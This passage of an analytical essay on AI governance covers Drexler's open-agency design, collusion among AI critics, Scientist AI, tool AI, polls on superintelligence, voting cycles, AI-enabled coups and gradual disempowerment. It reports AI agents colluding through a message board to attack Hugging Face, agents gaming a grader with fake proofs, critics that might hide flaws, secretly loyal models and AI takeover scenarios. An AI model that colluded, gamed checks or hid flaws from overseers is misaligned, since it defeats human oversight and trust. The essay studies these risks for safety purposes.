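The port is good evidence that many bounded jobs can add up to a large one without an agent with an open-ended goal. But it was about as favourable a case as one could choose. The old program already defines what the port should do, and engineers can compare the two versions by running the same tests on both. If the new version fails, they can go back to the old one. A health ministry planning vaccinations, by contrast, has no finished programme to copy and cannot withdraw a dose after giving it.

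Human supervision must also have been fairly limited. If the engineer worked ten hours every day, they had 110 hours for 50 workflows, or a little over two hours each. That may be plenty when tests catch most mistakes, but in a project without good tests, the same ratio would leave most of the judgment to the AI reviewers.

### Whether agents would win anyway

Even if the design works, competitors might do better without it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems confined to giving people information will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act on their own. A system that acts can choose its next experiment and learn from the result without waiting for a person to approve each step.

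Gwern criticizes systems that take no actions, whereas Drexler's design contains many agents, which could include models trained by reinforcement learning as long as each had a limited role. The point about learning is therefore more damaging to a pure question-answering system than to Drexler's design, though the point about waiting for people applies to both.

Suppose the vaccine programme involves 300 days of work and 20 decisions that take ministers three days each, for a total of 360 days. Cutting the ministers out would reduce that to 300 days. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the programme takes 90 days with the ministers and 30 without them, so cutting them out would make it three times as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more speed a ministry or company gives up by keeping people in charge.

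OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives only the speaker's personal views, argues that if a company can do almost everything without human labour, and people only slow it down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop directing it. If that happens everywhere, people lose control of the economy through ordinary competition, without any machine rebelling. The lecturer thinks many people expect this outcome but few say so, and does not welcome it.

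In 2019, Drexler expected competition to force people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as when to launch a defensive missile, but not strategic ones. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one in a minute. Leaders can also approve rapid responses in advance, as they do in nuclear strategy.

This is convincing for the few decisions at the top, but most of an organisation's decisions fall in the middle. At the software company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew. Ministers might still choose the vaccine but lose track of the thousands of smaller decisions that determine who gets it.

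### Whether one part contains the whole problem

Nate Soares presented Drexler with a dilemma in 2022. If every service is narrow, the services together can't do the thinking that makes superintelligence valuable. If one service is capable enough to do it, that service poses the whole alignment problem. Soares also expects that AI systems' abilities will at some point extend to new areas much better than their alignment does. In the vaccine programme, trouble is most likely in the planning model, which has to understand viruses, factories and ministers.

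Drexler accepts that some parts of an open agency will be extremely capable. He wrote that dividing the labour does not limit how capable each part can be, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. He argues that the planner can only make a proposal, which rivals will criticise and people may discard. To do serious harm, the planner would have to hide a flaw in its proposal that serves its own purposes and that no critic reports.

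The chance that the flaw gets past the critics depends on how likely each one is to report it and whether those chances are independent. Suppose there are 20 critics, each with a 10% chance of finding and reporting the flaw. If their chances are independent, the flaw gets past all of them with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they are identical copies that always react the same way, the probability is 90%. If the planner is so far ahead that each critic has only a 0.1% chance, the flaw gets through about 98% of the time even when the critics are independent.

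Soares is right that dividing the work doesn't eliminate the alignment problem. Instead of a planner with the right goals, developers need critics that are nearly as capable as the planner and that fail in different ways. This could be much easier to achieve, since developers can test critics by planting flaws for them to find. But the critics might still deliberately not report flaws they find.

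### Whether the parts would cooperate against their users

Drexler treats this as a question about incentives, and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If some refuse to take part | The rest can succeed without them | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
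| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that others can see | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

He argues that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. Developers use different models to get varied proposals, add critics assigned to disagree so that mistakes are caught, and limit communication to avoid unwanted dependencies. Collusion would then be a losing strategy even for a selfish system, because it couldn't rely on the others.

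The agents that attacked Hugging Face met nearly every condition in the middle column, except that there were many of them. Most were copies of one model, they had a message board, and the attack could succeed even if some of them stayed out. The case weakens Drexler's claim that practical engineering naturally excludes these conditions, but it doesn't refute him, because his design would have excluded most of them. Running a thousand copies of the best available model is simpler than developing several different ones, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart but didn't. The case also suggests that large numbers offer little protection when the systems are alike.

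Similar models do not always protect one another, though. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents based on its Gemini model and told the agents not to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating, so about 60% or more did neither.

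According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, some agents cheated by turning unsolved conjectures into statements that were true by definition. Other agents objected. They audited the fraudulent proofs, warned other agents, complained formally and proposed repairs to the grader, without human prompting. By contrast, METR found no agent in the records of the Hugging Face attack that had tried to alert a person. The two groups differed in their models, tasks and instructions, so nobody can say which difference mattered. But if a quarter of a system's critics would speak up, a conspiracy among even ten of them would usually fail, provided they decided independently and someone paid attention to their reports.

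The DeepMind researchers argue that taking away agents' approved channels only encourages them to create hidden ones, and they recommend channels that are attractive to use and easy to monitor. This is in tension with Drexler's list, which limits channels to as few as the work needs. Developers could follow both recommendations by monitoring the channels they allow and closing the others, but OpenAI tried to close the others and failed.

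A group of systems can also go wrong without any conspiracy. One reader of *The open agency model* objected that a system could drift toward an outcome nobody wants even if all of its parts were ethical, and that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies are notoriously hard to redirect. In the vaccine programme, changing the plan could become difficult even if no agent resisted. After a year of contracts, factory bookings and staff training for the protein vaccine, the ministers may be unable to justify the cost of switching to the spray.

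This matters beyond Drexler's own design. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, and that people must learn to orchestrate and govern them. If these agents communicated freely and had no fixed roles, they would have few of the safeguards that Drexler relies on.

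### What Drexler leaves unsaid

Owen Cotton-Barratt admires Drexler's work and offers some of the most useful criticism of it. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he argues that Drexler is showing people what AI they could build, rather than predicting how they will build it or quite telling them how to. He then lists questions that Drexler says little about: when people would want agents anyway, what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models, how the world Drexler describes might go badly wrong, and which technical or political work would help most.

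One commenter on the same essay was harsher, calling Drexler's 2026 overview "pretty seriously unreadable" and its metaphors too vague to explain any mechanism. That is unfair to his work as a whole, since his list of conditions for collusion is quite specific. But the complaint is partly right, because he doesn't estimate how many critics a project would need, how different they would have to be, or how often they could fail. Researchers could begin to find out by giving one long task to both a single agent and an agency built from the same model, and planting flaws in each.

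The most serious question is when people would want agents. Drexler accepts that the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, and concludes that safety also depends on strong defences against whatever they build. In his account of open agencies, he conceded that this may require human coordination that is hard to achieve. His architecture therefore shows how a careful ministry could steer very powerful AI, but it does not stop a careless one from connecting the same models into a single agent, which might finish the work sooner.

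### Scientist AI and tool AI

Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural-network research, wants to remove more agency than Drexler does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another answers questions by weighing what those theories imply. It answers in probabilities, so it should express doubt when the evidence fits several theories.

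Suppose the ministry asks whether a vaccine will cause serious harm. One theory, to which the system gives a 70% chance of being right, puts the risk at 1%. A rival theory with a 30% chance puts it at 20%. The answer is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

A system that used only the most probable theory would have reported a 1% risk. Bengio and his colleagues would also use a system that weighs competing theories as a guardrail, to block an agent's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm exceeded a limit. With a limit of 5%, it would block this vaccine until further research made the second theory less likely.

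The proposal addresses a weakness in Drexler's design, which depends on critics that might have reasons to keep quiet. A system built only to estimate what is true would have no such reasons. It is unclear whether developers can build one this capable, because it would have to learn honest probabilities about questions whose answers nobody can check. Someone could also easily make it part of an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and then takes that action.

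Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants people to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. Under his proposal, a system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist, as long as it did little else and started nothing on its own. He would keep companies from combining all three properties through laws, including limits on computing power and strict liability for harm.

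Drexler's vaccine agency is hard to classify under this scheme. Each executing agent may be narrow, but the programme as a whole is general and highly capable, and it is autonomous if people check on it only once a month. The result of Aguirre's test therefore depends on whether a regulator examines the individual agents or the whole programme. The two also disagree about restrictions. Drexler argues against justifying limits on AI development by assuming that people cannot safely use advanced AI without a breakthrough in alignment. Aguirre can reply, without relying on that assumption, that companies are already racing to build the agents Drexler considers unnecessary.

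### Ordinary safety engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI with methods much like those engineers already use for other hazardous systems. They list audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, and the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. In the vaccine programme, the protein designer could not spend money, and an unusual order would halt the purchasing agent until a person reviewed it. They also doubt that an organisation would give real power to a system that misread its instructions, because the system would first have to perform well in less important jobs.

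Much of this overlaps with Drexler, but he expects superintelligent abilities and designs for them, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that kind of power if people keep it under control. In a 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan maintained that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

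AI Futures Project expects that discontinuity within years and regards ordinary controls as a stopgap. Those controls may contain a system of roughly human ability, but a far more capable one could find flaws its overseers had not imagined, or persuade them to remove the controls. A record of good behaviour in minor jobs would not prove the system safe, because, like Carlsmith's employee, it might misbehave only once it was likely enough to succeed.

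The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Many of the failures were ordinary, such as an internet connection that should not have existed and warnings that OpenAI missed, and any safety engineer would have recommended the missing precautions. But some of the richest and most knowledgeable AI companies didn't take them, even when testing systems they knew were good at hacking. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. Ordinary engineering can make AI safe in the same way, as long as the failures leave people able to investigate them.

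## Which goals are broadly appealing

Drexler, Bengio and Aguirre all leave it to people to decide what powerful AI is for. In the vaccine example the choice was easy, because hardly anyone wants a respiratory virus to spread. Most goals are harder to judge, and people can judge them in at least four ways, which don't always give the same answer.

### Four tests

An economist might ask whether a goal is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one person better off than under some baseline and nobody worse off. The answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose an AI system would cut a translator's income from £40,000 to £30,000, but a foreign competitor would otherwise cut it to £20,000. The system would leave her worse off than she is today but better off than she would be without it. Someone can therefore make almost any plan look like an improvement by persuading people that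 the alternative is bad enough.

One test of a goal's broad appeal is whether people with different outlooks could all endorse it, each for their own reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). His main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights tend to promote welfare.

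People can also be wrong about what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

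A goal passes the remaining test if a fair procedure selected it, whatever its content. The procedure could be a real vote, or an imagined choice behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society.

### Malaria, long lives and the end of most jobs

| Test | Curing malaria | Living to 150 in good health | Automating most work |
|---|---|---|---|
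| Everyone gains | Nearly | Only if pensions and access change | Only if owners share the gains, and perhaps not even then |
| People endorse it for different reasons | Yes | As an option, more than as a common goal | For dangerous jobs, but not for most work |
| People would want it if better informed | Almost certainly | Unknown | Unknown |
| A fair procedure selects it | Yes | Probably, if everyone can get it | Probably only with guarantees for those who lose their jobs |

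A goal passes the strict Pareto test only if it leaves no one worse off, so anyone who profits from a bad situation can veto fixing it. Even curing malaria fails, because companies that make malaria drugs would lose sales. Governments could compensate them, but few people would think the cure had to wait for that.

A more serious doubt is that people could agree completely on a goal, such as curing most infections, and still reasonably oppose building the AI that would achieve it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper scientific understanding increases the power to harm along with the power to help. One of his examples is the accidental creation of a much deadlier form of mousepox. An AI that understood infections well enough to cure most of them might also help someone design a worse one.

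Longer lives would leave some people worse off unless other things changed too. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 works for 45 of their 65 adult years. If they lived to 150, they would have to retire at 110 to work the same proportion of their adult life. If they still retired at 65, younger workers would have to support them for 85 years. Some people also see mortality as part of a good life. They might let others take a life-extending treatment they would refuse themselves, but object to making longer life a project for everyone.

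Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as able as human experts, but only 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The difference between the systems probably doesn't explain the gap, because nearly equal shares considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop each (60% and 59%).

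In the same poll, 65% of respondents thought eliminating dangerous jobs was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to. Compensating workers could settle part of this conflict. If automation costs a worker a £30,000 salary and brings the owner an extra £50,000, the owner could pay the worker £35,000 and both would have more money than before. But the change is a Pareto improvement only if the owner actually pays, and the payment may not replace the purpose and standing of the job.

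Better information might not settle the question of work either. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people with few opportunities often learn to want less. A generation that had never had jobs might say it was content for that reason, which would be weak evidence that automation had been good for it. Gabriel also points out that a fully informed person can still want to hurt others. Yudkowsky tries to deal with this by asking what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, but that excludes hatred only in people who wish they didn't hate.

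Nobody can run Yudkowsky's test yet. He thought only a generally intelligent AI could run it, so people would have to build and trust such a system before they could use it to find out what they wanted from it.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three groups of equal size have to choose the first goal of a national AI programme: curing diseases (A), extending life (B) or automating work (C).

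| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option loses to another by two to one, although each group's own ranking is consistent.

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A. Such cycles weaken the fair-procedure test most when the procedure is majority voting, but other voting rules have their own problems. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can always meet a short list of mild conditions. A lottery would still be fair, but winning one doesn't show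 that a goal is broadly appealing.

The Pareto test can still be applied despite the cycle, but it doesn't determine which of the three programmes to choose. If every group would rather have any of them than none, all three pass when compared with having no programme, but switching from one to another always leaves some group worse off. An overlapping consensus has the same limit, since the groups could agree to have a programme without agreeing on which one.

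Yudkowsky's test might break the cycle because it considers how strongly people feel. He writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. But the test requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which is hard to do without controversy. If the three groups felt equally strongly and kept their rankings after learning more, the cycle would remain, and the system would have no agreement to act on.

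### Goods that depend on having more than others

Some goals can't be broadly appealing because one person can achieve them only if another fails. Status and military advantage are examples. Suppose two rival countries can each build an AI weapon at a cost of 10. If only one builds it, the advantage is worth 30 to that country, for a net gain of 20, and its rival loses 30. If both build it, neither has an advantage and each has lost 10.

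Both countries would be better off if neither built the weapon than if both did. But each does better by building it, whatever its rival does. It gains 20 instead of nothing if the rival holds back, and loses 10 instead of 30 if the rival builds. The two countries can share the goal of mutual restraint, provided each can check that the other is keeping to it. Military superiority can't be a shared goal, even if most people in both countries support it, because only one country can have it.

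Polls can hide this problem because they usually cover one country at a time. If 60% of people in China agreed with the 60% of Americans who saw competition as a good reason to develop AI, each group would want its own country to win. Support for the race also depends on how the question is asked. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that made 1,277 American adults choose between safe and responsible development and the US staying ahead. Safe and responsible development was more important to 73%, and staying ahead was more important to 23%.

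Drexler hopes that abundance will make such contests less attractive. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a country that kept a half share would be a hundred times richer, and seizing the other half could only double that. This is a good reason not to fight over food or energy, but it is much less persuasive to a government that wants to be stronger than its neighbour, or fears its neighbour wants the same.

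### Amodei's picture of a good future

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that many different attempts to picture a good world would lead to roughly the one he describes. He imagines AI compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also discusses mental health, poverty, peace, and work and meaning.

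That is plausible for disease and poverty, but his plan for peace is much harder for everyone to support. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that cooperate. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this strategy a delusion because the coalition would be racing to build something nobody knows how to control.

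Even if the coalition could control advanced AI, the countries left behind could not share its goal of superiority, because the coalition can be superior only if others are weaker. Those countries might still prefer joining to resisting, but it would be odd to call a goal broadly appealing because its supporters had made resisting it unattractive.

Amodei's essay offers a fairly specific goal for medicine but mostly leaves open what the goal for work should be. He thinks the present economic system will eventually stop making sense if AI can do nearly everything cheaply, and that society will need to discuss what should replace it.

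### Asking the public how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic tried to find shared principles by asking people. It already trained its models on a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how 1,002 American adults produced a public version. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

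The researchers used the pattern of votes to divide participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, but this objection is only partly right. If everyone in the larger group and 58% of the smaller one support a statement, overall support is about 86%, but the score is 0.58 and the statement fails. If 86% of each group supports it, overall support is the same, but the score is 0.74 and it passes. In effect, each group can block what the other wants, but a minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no such protection.

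Participants agreed more than one might expect, with the median statement scoring 0.70. A model trained on the public constitution did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But participants never had to make trade-offs. Someone could vote both for protecting free speech and for banning racist remarks, and the researchers left the model to resolve the conflict.

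OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested preferences on examples instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 chatbot requests and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's rules, the Model Spec. The people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that measures agreement on which of two answers is better, random choices would have matched 50% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

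All the participants could read English, and OpenAI chose requests on which people might reasonably differ. The company changed some of its rules as a result, but it made the final decisions itself and did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected their views. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a worldwide consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion. Neither experiment included much discussion, and the American one couldn't have found a worldwide consensus. The experiments do show that a company can find widely supported principles for a chatbot's manners, but those are a much smaller matter than whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

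### Whether to build it at all

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories included the Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It is hard to think of a positive programme that all three would sign, so the statement is a good example of an overlapping consensus.

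Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll opposed developing superhuman AI, either at all or until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said it should never be developed and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. A reliable method of steering AI would meet the second group's condition but would not address the first group's objection.

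Only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Tegmark took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the opposition, because Bryson Gillette classed 16% as supporting development, either at full speed or through normal business processes, and another 16% as ambiguous. Respondents had also just read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, which may have made them more cautious.

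Later polls found similar majorities. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The sample and the question differed from those of 2025, so the figures don't show whether opposition has fallen.

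That month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some supporters may have wanted only one. The bill also covers only superintelligence that can resist shutdown, so voters could support it without objecting to superintelligence that people can shut down.

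When pollsters ask about AI in general, people mostly want it slowed, not stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports this from a survey of 2,051 American adults. Most of them also hoped for medical breakthroughs and thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Many evidently want both a slower pace and a lead over China, which are hard to combine unless China slows down too.

### Harms to avoid and futures to build

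People will probably agree more easily on what to prevent than on what to pursue, because a hundred people might each favour a different future and still agree on which would be worst. Gabriel sees this pattern in human rights. Rights that forbid harming people have wide support but give little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support worldwide.

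Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule, under which his superintelligence would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, it calculates an 80% chance that we would greatly value cheesecake if we were far wiser and more intelligent, for reasons we can't understand now. He thinks this might not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably is one to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay he had doubts about making this rule part of the starting design, because requiring so much agreement could make a flawed design hard to improve.

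Some of the survey evidence seems to contradict this. Over half of the principles in Anthropic's public constitution encouraged good behaviour, such as being friendly, whereas the company's own version focused more on avoiding bad behaviour. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, no harm got as much agreement as the most popular benefits. 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 66% called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

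However, the 23% who called extinction a bad reason presumably didn't want humanity to go extinct. They may have thought it unlikely, or found the question confusing. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI in an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. This supports the first explanation. People can agree that an outcome would be terrible and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

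The most widely shared aims in an AP-NORC poll included keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to do each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

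People seem to agree more easily on which harms to avoid than on a complete picture of the future, but a goal's appeal probably depends more on how much people would have to give up for it than on whether it is positive or negative. Curing a disease is a positive goal that requires most people to give up very little, and it has more support than a ban on superintelligence, which would prevent a harm but might also delay cures. Keeping AI under human control has about as much support as curing disease, partly because nobody has yet told voters what they would have to give up for it.

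## Whether those who control AI would choose such goals

Nearly everyone would like AI to cure diseases, but few people will have a say in what the most powerful systems do. Those decisions belong to the companies that train them, the governments that buy or regulate them, and anyone who gets hold of a copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that the outcome will be all or nothing and will depend on alignment alone. Obedient AI could still serve ends few people share. A few individuals could use it to cause mass harm, a small group could use it to take power, or most people could slowly lose their influence without anybody planning it.

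### Misuse by a few people

A group that wants to kill a great many people needs money, equipment and skilled members, and such groups seldom have all three. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It was surprisingly well organised and well funded, and it injured thousands of people, but it fell far short of its aims. AI that gave expert scientific help to anyone who asked would supply much of the skill these groups lack.

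Misuse can therefore be disastrous even if almost everyone uses AI well. Suppose a billion people have access to a system that could help with such an attack, and one in ten million would want that help. That is a hundred people, and safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still leave one person able to get help.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performs very badly when asked for a virus that infects people. Nielsen thinks others could quickly undo this by training it further on the missing data, because the developers released both the model and its training code. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be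 far more helpful with pandemic agents. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, which protects against misuse until someone steals the model or releases an equally capable one.

### Nielsen's objection to alignment

Nielsen concludes that aligned AI is the wrong target because the same scientific knowledge can both help and harm. Armed forces and many companies have reasons to want models without safeguards, so he expects somebody to build them whatever the leading developers do.

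Nielsen compares making AI safe to making matches safe. Societies rely on fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, not on matches that can't burn a house down. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He calls this kind of work "external alignment" and thinks AI companies have little reason to pay for it. They do pay for technical alignment, because customers want products that do what they ask. Market-driven safety works well in aviation, where a crash immediately does the industry serious harm, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people who never bought the product.

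Nielsen's point about incentives seems right, and it is a reason not to treat progress on steering as progress on safety in general. But technical alignment is still a reasonable target, even if it isn't the only one, and he keeps it as part of the larger problem. The comparison with matches is also imperfect, because a well-trained AI system, unlike a match, can often distinguish an arsonist from a cook. Many external defences, such as faster vaccine design, will also need reliable AI.

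How much the safeguards help depends largely on how long unrestricted models take to match restricted ones, because defenders can use the restricted models to prepare in the meantime. A gap of two years would give them time to do so, but a gap of two weeks would give them hardly any.

Nielsen acknowledges a drawback of external defences. Surveillance often plays an important part in fire, nuclear and aviation safety, and it gives the people watching power over the people they watch. He hopes for designs that limit this power, such as encryption that lets a DNA manufacturer screen an order for dangerous sequences without exposing the rest of it, but he says nobody yet knows how to do this in general. Until someone does, a government that uses powerful AI to find terrorists will also be able to use it to find its critics.

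### Taking power with obedient machines

People who overthrow a government, or who refuse to leave office, need soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with them. Any of these people can refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, examine what happens when AI can do their work in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three routes to power:

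- The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- Someone trains a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions, including armed forces, then adopt.
- A few people keep the best systems for strategy and hacking to themselves.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer human accomplices. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%.

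Developers could restore some of this check by training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and his colleagues recommend this, along with independent audits for secret loyalties and access to the strongest systems for more than one institution. But unlike people, copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so an AI workforce might refuse as a whole or not at all.

A system trained this way would also deliberately disobey its commander. That is compatible with steering the system only if "the people in charge" means an institution with rules rather than whoever has access to it.

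One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter has to trust the AI. Someone who uses machines to bypass other people can't easily rely on those people to control the machines, so a human coup could make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This should deter a plotter who doubts that the AI is loyal. Better steering would remove that doubt, so the same research that makes an AI takeover less likely could make a human one more tempting.

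Exclusive access is already disputed. In September 2026, advocacy groups wrote to President Trump about a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to leading AI models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks him to publish the rules. There is a good reason for early access, since it lets officials look for dangerous abilities before the public gets a model. But it also gives officials those abilities first, and if the rules stay secret, legislators and courts will find it hard to tell which purpose the access serves.

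### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. The paper suggests that the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

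In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, income would no longer go mainly to them, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Suppose a state raises £100 billion a year, including £80 billion from taxes on wages and workers' spending. A general strike threatens most of its revenue. If £90 billion later comes from the profits of AI companies, a strike threatens at most £10 billion. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses much less revenue by ignoring them.

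Competition would encourage this, since keeping people in charge slows a firm down. Young people would also have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over. The warning signs might not come early. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. By then, the companies that gained most could be using their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

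The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are comfortable but no longer decide the direction of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Throughout, every AI system could be doing what its owner asked, and the paper describes no conspiracy among them.

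That last possibility is a problem for the argument, because the money an AI system earns goes to its owner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems might in effect own themselves, but governments don't have to permit that. If AI stays steerable, people who own a lot of it are more likely to buy influence at everyone else's expense than to hand power to machines. They might still lose control if they left their decisions to systems too fast to supervise.

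*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because millions of people who had just lost their jobs could still vote to interrupt that progress. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, although oil revenue makes its government less dependent on taxing wages. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and there is no precedent for the kind of state Kulveit and colleagues are asking about, which would not need its citizens for this work.

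### Whether abundance would make rivals cooperate

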